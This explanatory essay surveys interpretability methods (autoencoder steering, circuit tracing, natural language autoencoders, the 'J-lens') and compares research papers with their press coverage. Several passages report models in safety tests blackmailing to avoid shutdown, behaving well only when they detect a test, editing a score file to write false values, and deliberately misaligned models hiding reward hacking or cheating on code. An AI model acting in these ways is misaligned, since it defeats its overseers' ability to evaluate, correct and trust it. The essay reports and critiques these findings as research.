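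The features did help find such accidents. A feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team cleaned the data before the final comparison, and the cleaning also helped the ordinary probe.

After this work, the team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues wrote that the tools were not useless, but they no longer expected them to be a "game-changer" and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. The probing results alone would not have changed their course, and they also cited *AxBench* and other negative findings. Among these, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that simpler methods matched several apparent successes of autoencoders. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*,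 the same researchers admitted that they had been "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they worked hard on a baseline.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into meaningful parts might not produce probes that generalise better. He therefore took the DeepMind result as evidence more about the limits of interpretability on this task than about autoencoders. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the gap was still large enough to suggest a failure to find the right concepts, and that the decision was based on a series of disappointments. Marks's objection does not apply to *AxBench*, which measured steering directly.

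### Choosing features by their effects

Several researchers suspected that people had been steering with the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separated features that mainly recognise something in the input from features that mainly influence the output. To find the second kind, they amplified a feature while the model continued the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how likely the model then was to produce words associated with that feature. A feature active on the word "primary" had almost no influence by this measure, and when they steered with it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly. A feature associated with hair scored high, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

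On one layer of Gemma-2-9B in the *AxBench* test, the features with high output scores averaged 0.546. This was close to LoRA's 0.602 and nearly three times the 0.191 that Wu and colleagues had reported for autoencoders. Selecting features accounts for only part of this improvement, because Arad and colleagues got 0.293 from the same method before discarding any. Prompting scored 1.075, about twice as high as the selected features.

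The strongest defence of steering so far in 2026 is *Steering LLMs?* by Jørgensen and Hansen (2026). They replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had attached to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For each forum, they kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag such as "baseball". With tags from several of the forums, steering did about as well as LoRA. It also brought in the named concept almost as well as prompting did, although prompting still scored higher overall.

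Both results support the view that *AxBench* underrated autoencoders, partly because of bad labels and poor feature selection. But they do not show that developers can turn any concept they choose up or down. The researchers started with features and kept those that passed their filters, whereas a developer starts with a concept and needs a feature for it.

Even Anthropic still finds it difficult to predict which features will steer a model. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model "What is the color of grass?" and found two active features that both appeared to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to represent the codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed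 that feature, the model gave the code for blue.

Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A perfect ranking would score 0, and guessing would average 0.5. Given only the texts that most strongly activated each feature, the usual basis for a label, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding information about the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. The researchers asked readers to treat these as preliminary findings, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) reported a similar difficulty with statistical methods of selection, because the features that correlate best with a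 behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it.

### Steering as a test of labels

Anthropic explained in October 2024 that its researchers had first steered features to verify their interpretations of them, so defenders can fairly reply that the original work was never meant to provide reliable control. If turning up a supposed bridge feature fills the answers with bridges, the label is probably right, even if the effect is crude. Jørgensen and Hansen similarly describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it less useful in a product but still valuable for checking that a label reflects a real cause. But Anthropic also wrote in the same post that the early examples had led it to think steering might be a promising way to modify a model's outputs, so the hope of practical control came from Anthropic as well as from an excited public.

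The DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion about which tasks suit autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) judged them "pretty great" for suggesting explanations researchers had not thought of. He said they perform worse than linear probes and simple steering directions when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

Steering with simple directions has had practical successes. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly in Anthropic's alignment tests partly because it could detect that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness, and the model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did not improve on it.

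Features can still help researchers find the cause of a behaviour. Goel and colleagues examined several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and only that feature led the model to blackmail when the researchers turned it up.

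## Headlines about reading an AI's thoughts

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, a method for following a model's calculation from the prompt to the answer, and announced them in a post titled *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. In May 2026 the company released a tool that describes activations in English. The post announcing it, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), had the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The title and subtitle suggest that researchers can read what a model is thinking. The researchers claimed less in their papers, and journalists and bloggers differed in how many of the stated limits they reported.

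### How circuit tracing works

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information from one token to another, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each token. A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at one layer, but not how the model calculates with them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out a way to follow the calculation:

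1. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the output of every block of neurons from its input, using only a few active features at a time. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They put the transcoder in place of the neurons. This gives them a "replacement model", whose features are easier to label than neurons.
3. The replacement model makes errors, so for the prompt they are studying they add back whatever is missing at each layer. They also copy the original model's attention patterns. The two models then give identical outputs.
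4. They draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible next tokens affect one another. An arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value $A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The arrows arriving at a feature add up to its total input.
5. They remove the least influential features, which typically shrinks the graph tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. They group features with similar meanings by hand.
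6. They suppress or strengthen features in the original model and check whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts.

The experiments on the original model are essential because the added corrections guarantee that the replacement model gives the same output. The match is therefore no evidence that both models reach that output in the same way.

In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Working back from "rabbit", they found important features that were active on the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to improvise until the last word and only then look for a rhyme. Features for the sound of "grab it" raised activity in features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". To illustrate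 with invented numbers, a sound feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 1.5 to the "rabbit" feature would add 3 to that feature's input.

The researchers then tested this on the original model. Claude ended its line with "habit" when they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and with "green" when they added the "green" feature. These changes affected the ending only when made at the line break. When the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time, often writing a different sentence to reach it. This is good causal evidence that the model sometimes selects an ending in advance and writes towards it.

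Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so "sometimes" is an important qualification. The transcoder may have lacked the right features for the rest, or the model may not always plan.

No single number measures how much of the model's computation the method captures. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for a small 18-layer model, without corrections, on prompts that the small model got right but not with high confidence. The replacement predicted the same next token as the small model half the time. They reported no such figure for Claude.

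Copying the attention patterns also limits the graph, which shows that information moved between words but not why. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the text of option B but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

### Coverage of circuit tracing

Anthropic's post introduced the word "thoughts". The papers' titles refer to circuits and biology, and Lindsey and colleagues put quotation marks around "thought processes". In the post, Anthropic used quotation marks inconsistently, writing in one passage that Claude "began 'thinking'" of rhymes and in another that it "thinks of possible rhyming words in advance". Two months later, Anthropic began *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* by recalling its method "to trace the thoughts of a large language model", although it explained in the next paragraph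 that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the model's steps.

*Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (Kahn, 2025) appeared in Fortune the day the release came out. The article opens by reporting that researchers say they have made "a fundamental breakthrough" in understanding exactly how large language models work. Anthropic's post referred to "significant progress" and did not use the word "breakthrough". Kahn also compared the method to an fMRI brain scan, while Anthropic had compared it to a microscope.

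The body of the article is more careful. Kahn wrote that Claude plans ahead "at least when it comes to certain kinds of tasks", and ended with two paragraphs on the method's drawbacks. The main limits survived to different degrees:

| Limit | Papers | Anthropic's post | Fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts | Yes | No | No |
| Planned words appeared in about half of the poems | Yes | No | No |
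| The method captures only part of the computation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It does not explain attention | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human time for each short prompt | 1–2 hours, plus checks | "A few hours" | "Several hours" |
| It could easily miss computation that matters for safety | Yes | Only a mention of "future refinement" | No |

Kahn told readers about an important limit, attention, that the company had left out of its own post. The estimate of human effort also became less flattering when it was reported to the public. Both public accounts omitted the two success rates, which readers would need to judge how typical the rabbit example was. Because the drawbacks came last, anyone who read only the first half of the article would have missed them all.

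Kahn seems to have reversed one finding. According to Anthropic's post, Claude described its working honestly when it needed an easy square root, but sometimes invented a calculation when it needed the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily compute. Kahn wrote that the model makes up its reasoning on "an easier question" that it can answer almost instantly, and supported this with a quotation from Joshua Batson that closely matches the post's sentence about the cosine.

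Batson, a researcher, made the article's boldest prediction. He told Kahn that "in another year or two" people would know more about how these models think than about how people think, because researchers can run any experiment they want on a model. That is a good reason, since nobody can switch off a single concept in a person's brain and replay the same moment. But Lindsey and colleagues had just reported that they failed to get a satisfying account of about three in four prompts.

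VentureBeat reported in its headline that Anthropic's scientists had exposed how AI actually thinks and discovered that it "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies". The article itself quotes Batson as saying that inside the model "it's just a bunch of numbers". "Secretly" suggests concealment, but the planning is hidden from users only in the way that all activations are.

The word "lies" refers to an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a hard maths problem with a wrong hint about the answer. Claude worked backwards from the hint and presented the result as if it had calculated it. In the post, Anthropic called this motivated reasoning. It called the invented cosine calculation "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for giving an answer without caring whether it is true. A liar believes a statement is false and wants someone else to believe it, and the experiments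 established neither about Claude. Even so, Kahn also wrote that Claude is capable of "lying", and Anthropic had encouraged this reading by writing that it had caught the model "in the act" of making up "fake reasoning".

Other reports stayed closer to the evidence. Time began with the couplet and the researchers' surprise, kept the quotation marks around "thinking", and said in its headline only that the tool "could" decode AI's inner mysteries. Waters (2025) promised a lot in the headline, *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought*, but named both papers in the article and called them "a step toward understanding" these models. The technology site TechSpot had the most cautious opening. It warned readers not to assume that anyone had worked out how language models work, and said Anthropic had mapped "some of" Claude's inner workings.

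In *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the IBM scientist Kaoutar El Maghraoui instead compared the internal structures that models develop to "associative memory", and said IBM had seen similar behaviour in its own models.

### How natural language autoencoders work

An attribution graph takes a trained person an hour or more to read. A natural language autoencoder produces ordinary sentences instead, which makes it much easier to use and also much easier to mistake for a transcript of thoughts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built the tool from copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a text $z$ of a few paragraphs. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to produce the original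 activation. Training makes this error as small as possible on average:

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always outputting the average activation, and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect. Their tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

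The formula does not require $z$ to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the score rose while the text turned into gibberish. To prevent this, the team first trained the verbaliser to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. For these summaries, the team asked Opus to imagine what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about", and acknowledged that this "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

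In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation even if it describes that activation wrongly, much as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it. An example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how this could happen. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's output wrongly described the passage as mentioning a particular source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". The false detail still relates to the right subject, so it could help the reconstructor.

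Chalnev, a researcher who independently developed a similar tool, found the same problem. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's explanations were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the tool did, and Chalnev concluded that the high score mostly confirmed "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

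### What the explanations got right and wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations for information they knew should be in the activations. Scores on five such tests rose during training for three Claude models, although some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on one test with the tool for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers noted that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are useful for comparing versions of the tool but do not show that it is needed.

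They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The explanations made false claims about the input text "at a substantial rate", and training did not reduce that rate. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. These checks were possible because anyone can compare an explanation with the text the model was reading, whereas there is no such text for checking a claim about what the model believes.

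Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a worse pattern in other models, where training made the explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Chen proposed a different training signal that kept most of the benefit and slowed the growth of unsupported details. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tried another remedy. Their method reconstructs the source text from the activation, then has a separate model answer questions about that text, which users can also inspect.

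Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other evidence alongside the explanations in their case studies. In their most convincing case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in another language. In one conversation, the explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

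Other checks gave weaker support. The team repeated the carrot couplet with Opus 4.6 and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, throughout the explanation. They converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. In another case, a hidden instruction rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made Claude give odd numbers more often. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up and did not seem reproducible through Anthropic's public service.

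The result that attracted the most attention was about test awareness, which had helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well in Anthropic's earlier safety tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations at 50 random points in Claude's response in each conversation and counted the conversation as "aware" if any explanation referred to a test. More than 5% of conversations counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test in its answers.

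The researchers couldn't check what the model believed, so they changed conditions that should affect it. The measure was higher on tests than on real conversations. It rose when they steered the model towards test awareness, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. This supports the claim that the tool detects something related to test awareness. But in a blackmail scenario, the tool detected Claude's suspicion less often than Claude openly mentioned it, because the 50 points usually fell elsewhere in a long response.

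### From the 2026 paper to the headlines

Anthropic's post openly told readers about the tool's most important limit, which is that its explanations "can be wrong". The company gave an example of an invented quotation and warned that the same fault could affect claims about Claude's reasoning, where it would be harder to catch. It also explained that training counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

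The post's opening and choice of verbs gave a stronger impression. It began by saying that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had written that the explanations "suggest" Claude Mythos Preview was reasoning about how to mislead a grader, but the post said the tool "revealed" that Claude was thinking about how to avoid detection.

The post also omitted a caveat about its percentages. According to the post, the tool's explanations "indicate that Claude is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems" in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. The comparison is informative, but the researchers had warned against treating such a figure as an absolute rate, partly because the choice of 50 points was arbitrary. If each explanation had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, checking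 50 points would flag $1 - 0.994^{50}$, or about 26%, of conversations, and checking 100 would flag about 45%, with no change in the model.

The post handled the auditing result better. An AI auditor with the tool found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model in 12–15% of attempts, without access to the data that had caused that motive. Auditors with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. Anthropic called the exercise a "toy model" and said it interpreted the results cautiously.

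Shorter versions had less room for such details. Anthropic opened its announcement on X, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by saying that models like Claude "talk in words but think in numbers". It went on to say that the explanations were imperfect. The software company MindStudio went further in *Anthropic Natural Language Autoencoders*, whose headline continues "How Researchers Can Now Read Claude's Thoughts".

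Some independent writers corrected this impression. Petkov, in *An MRI For LLMs*, wrote that the tool was a kind of trained translator and "not Claude confessing what it really thinks". Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, used a title as bold as Anthropic's but included a detail that the company's post had omitted. He wrote that the explanations sound like an inner monologue partly because the team began by training the verbaliser on Opus's guesses about what a model's thoughts would be. The wording of an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model has an inner voice.

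### The dispute over mental vocabulary

Supporters of mental vocabulary can argue that it is sometimes the most accurate short description of an experiment. Lindsey and colleagues made this case for "planning", writing that the couplet had the "signatures of planning" because the model represented several possible endings in advance, and because changing the favoured ending changed the words leading up to it. A description in terms of features and line breaks would be longer, and most readers could not use it to predict what happens when someone suppresses "rabbit". The word "planning" makes that prediction easy, and the experiment could have proved it wrong.

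Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used "belief" in a similar way. They treated Claude's belief that it was being tested as a hidden quantity, predicted what should raise or lower it, and checked those predictions. Psychologists also infer beliefs they cannot observe directly. Using the word this way does not require a view on whether Claude is conscious.

Critics object that such words bring in untested assumptions. "Thoughts" is harder to defend than "planning" for this reason. In its 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that "we don't know what thoughts an activation actually encodes", which assumes that it encodes thoughts and leaves only their content to discover. None of the experiments compared an activation that encodes a thought with one that does not, so no result could have counted against the word. Anthropic had been more careful in its older information sheet for business customers, where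 it wrote that researchers could "to some limited degree" work out what models are "thinking", and put that last word in quotation marks.

Šekrst and Geld raise a more specific objection, comparing the verbaliser's explanations to a chatbot's written reasoning. People may take that reasoning as a report of how the chatbot reached its answer, although training has only taught it to produce suitable text. Šekrst and Geld also cite psychological research in which people's accounts of their own behaviour did not match its causes.

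Anthropic's 2025 research had already shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one estimating the size of the total and another working out the last digit. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, it instead described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. The verbaliser is also a language model producing a plausible account of a calculation, so its fluency is no reason to trust that account.

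Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why the verbaliser might be more reliable than asking Claude directly. It receives one activation instead of the whole conversation, so it has less material to guess from. And training rewards it for conveying as much of the activation as possible, so its reports might be honest even if the original model's would not be. They also acknowledged that the verbaliser could draw inferences that go beyond the activation, which a simple linear probe is less able to do.

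When an explanation contains a mental word, researchers still have to decide what it refers to. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the explanations included references to deception. These references appeared only at the answer itself and not in the words before it, so the researchers concluded that the model was registering the mismatch, though a headline writer could have reported that it was planning to deceive its user. They then traced the answer with an attribution graph and found that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the calculator.

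## The 2026 "global workspace" release: paper, company post and coverage compared

On 6 July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had found a small collection of patterns inside Claude that the model can report on and reason with, while most of its processing goes on without them. The company compared this collection to the "global workspace", an idea from neuroscience about how people become aware of information. The paper, the post for general readers, the video and the demonstration all concern the same research, so their claims are easy to compare.

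According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly without awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. The person can then talk about it, reason with it and act on it. Philosophers call this availability access consciousness and distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) tests Claude for the functions that go with access consciousness and takes no position on how those functions relate to experience.

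### How the Jacobian lens works

At the last layer of a language model, a fixed matrix, $W_U$, converts the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An older tool called the logit lens applies this matrix early, to an activation $h_\ell$ from some earlier layer $\ell$, to see which words the model would favour if it stopped there:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

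Here "norm" rescales the activation, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens works fairly well in late layers but often returns gibberish in earlier ones, where the model may store the same concept along a different direction.

Gurnee and colleagues corrected for this with a matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

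The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final activation at token $t'$ changes in response to a small change in each number in the earlier activation at token $t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over tokens, all the tokens that follow them, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text. Averaging picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later, rather than its effect in one passage. If $J_\ell$ leaves activations unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

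For example, suppose activations have only two numbers, and $W_U$ reads the score for "chair" from the first and the score for "spider" from the second. An early layer stores "spider" in the first number, giving the activation $(5, 0)$, and later layers move it to the second. The logit lens would give "chair" a score of 5 and "spider" a score of 0. The Jacobian captures the later move, so $J_\ell h_\ell = (0, 5)$ and "spider" gets a score of 5.

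Each token in the vocabulary ends up with its own direction $v_i$ at each layer. The researchers define the J-space as every point that a few of these directions can produce together:

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \geq 0, \quad |S| \leq k$$

The J-space consists of certain patterns in the same activations that carry everything else, though its name suggests a separate compartment. One reader found that several people had misunderstood it after the release. Each pattern combines the directions for a set $S$ of at most $k$ chosen tokens, where $k$ is usually no more than 25. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so without this limit the directions could combine to produce any activation.

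### From spider to ant

The best-known experiment uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens lists it in the middle layers.

To find out whether Claude uses this pattern, the researchers exchanged it for "ant". Let $c_s$ and $c_a$ be the amounts of the spider direction $v_s$ and the ant direction $v_a$ in the activation $h$. The new activation is:

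$$h' = h + (c_s - c_a)(v_a - v_s)$$

With invented numbers, let $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_a = (0, 1, 0)$ and $h = (3,\ 0.5,\ 2)$. The activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", so the swap adds $2.5 \times (-1, 1, 0)$ and gives $(0.5,\ 3,\ 2)$. This exchanges the two amounts and leaves the third number, which stands for everything else, unchanged. When the researchers made this kind of swap at every token, Claude answered "6".

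The animal swap could also have produced that result by inserting the answer directly, since the spider direction might already contain a little of "8" and the ant direction a little of "6". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared it with a swap of the answers themselves. If the animal swap worked only by inserting the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth in the model, but the animal swap took effect about 17% earlier. This is good evidence that Claude works out the animal first and then uses it to get the answer.

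On 50 two-step factual questions, the swap produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

### How much depends on the J-space

The spider result alone doesn't show that the J-space deserves special attention, since other parts of the activation might carry the concept just as well. To test this, the researchers recorded Claude's activation for each of many concepts, subtracted an average over other concepts, and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

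They then asked Claude to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Replacing one sport with another in the J-space part put the new sport among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. An equally large change to the other part did so in 5%. The difference was smaller on two-step questions, where changes to the J-space part succeeded 61% of the time and changes to the other part 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

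A workspace should also make one piece of information available for many purposes. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China", Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent all changed to match. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the same procedure worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

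Some tasks did not need the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

In a broader test, they removed the ten most active word-linked directions at every token across a range of layers, except those for words Claude was about to write. Scores for classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions barely changed. Scores for two-step reasoning fell almost to zero at the heaviest setting. Summaries, translations, sonnets and trivia answers became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on school maths problems dropped much less when Claude could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the steps internally.

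### What the lens found in safety tests

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to scenarios from Anthropic's safety audits. In one, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens listed "leverage" and part of the word "blackmail", along with "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words suggesting that the situation was artificial, the share of responses calling the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. In the large majority of runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

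*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) suggested a more mundane explanation for part of this effect. Removing the direction for "fake" may stop Claude from writing such words in its reasoning, and what a model writes influences what it does next. Nanda still expected some real effect, because the unmodified model had never attempted blackmail, even when it did not mention a test.

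In another case, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, and the model ignored them without explanation. The lens listed "fake" and "injection", which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate a model. In a third case, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as it wrote the false values.

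The researchers also examined two models that their colleagues had deliberately made misaligned. One had learned to exploit biases in the systems that graded its answers, and to hide that it did so. The lens listed "reward" or "bias" at the start of its responses, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", while the logit lens listed neither. The other model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary requests for code, the lens listed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", most strongly when the researchers forced the response to begin with "I".

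It is easy to read too much into these words. In the blackmail scenario, the lens also listed "murder" and "assassination" just before Claude's turn to respond, but the unmodified model did not attempt blackmail in any of the 180 runs. A reader of the release compared this to a law-abiding police officer who notices opportunities for crime all day. Anyone using the lens as an alarm would need to know how often such words appear when nothing is wrong, and Nanda asked for more data on this.

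Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the J-space is enough to monitor a model. Well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space, as continuing a Spanish text does, and a plan might have no name that fits in a single token. The lens also lists words without showing how they relate, and some lists make no sense to the researchers. They do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, and they cannot predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

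### From the paper to the post, video and demonstration

Anthropic's post for general readers includes some of these limits. It says that the lens is imperfect and can find only concepts that match a single token, and that nobody knows what decides which concepts enter the J-space. Anthropic also reported a control for one result. When the researchers removed the J-space while Claude described what it was like to be itself, the language became flat and mechanical, but the same thing happened when Claude described another person's experience. This makes the result weaker evidence of an inner life than it would be without the control.

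Other details changed on the way to the public:

| Point | Gurnee and colleagues | Anthropic's post | Axios |
|---|---|---|---|
| One swap changes many kinds of answer | 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength | The successful France example, with no success rate | No mention |
| Capacity of the J-space | About 25 active directions, but only about six unrelated words | "Only a few dozen concepts" | "Small" |
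| The logit lens | Captures much of the same structure, less reliably | No mention | No mention |
| Blackmail after removing signs of test awareness | 13 of 180 runs | "Some of the time" | No mention |
| The misaligned coding model | Learned to cheat on programming tasks, and wider misbehaviour followed | Trained "in a way that led it to" sabotage code | "Secretly trained to sabotage code", quoting the company |
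| Monitoring for misbehaviour | Useful but not sufficient | Imperfect but promising | "Could be key" |
| Whether Claude has experiences | No position | Not shown by these experiments | Not shown |

One reader objected that the post oversold the method by never mentioning the logit lens. Anthropic could have reported a favourable comparison from the paper's appendices. The new lens was better than the logit lens at finding unspoken intermediate concepts on all six kinds of prompt, though only modestly so on two-step questions, and swaps along its directions succeeded substantially more often. Without this comparison, people could easily conclude that nobody had been able to look for such concepts before. The same reader thought the overlap between the two lenses did not weaken the workspace finding and might even strengthen it, which seems right because two different tools detected much of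 the same structure.

In the post, "few dozen concepts" refers to directions. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read so far were in the J-space at any one time, and only one or two at a single layer. When the list consisted of animals, nearly all 80 appeared by the time Claude had read the first few. The researchers concluded that the model was representing one category through many related words.

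Anthropic also wrote in the post that Claude's workspace consists almost entirely of words, and suggested that this is because producing words is the only kind of action Claude can take. A reader asked whether the technique could have found anything else, which it could not, because every direction in the lens corresponds to a token. Gurnee and colleagues had acknowledged that their account might be incomplete, but the post leaves out this possibility.

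The post also oversimplifies what Claude can do without its J-space. It says the model can still recall simple facts but loses "its higher-order cognitive functions". Claude could still answer multiple-choice knowledge questions, but its trivia answers got much worse, and its maths held up fairly well when it wrote out its working. The post is also less cautious than the paper about an experiment in which the researchers told Claude not to think about something. The word "damn" appeared in the J-space in 82% of trials, and Anthropic wrote that it was as though Claude were recognising its own lapse. In the paper, the researchers called this interpretation speculative, because the instruction itself might have triggered the word.

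Anthropic's account of a new training method is closer to the evidence. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. The model's dishonesty score on a test about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect during the test. Removing the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honest" raised the score to 0.22, so the company had good grounds for writing that the lens showed why the training worked. On a second test, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, but the same kind of removal raised it only to 0.23, so much of that improvement must have another explanation.

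The video had less room for qualifications. Axios quoted its statement that "we can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us", which does not mention that the lens can miss things. The description of the coding model also became simpler and more sinister. Its developers had trained it on documents about cheating and then on programming tasks, but had not directly trained the wider misbehaviour.

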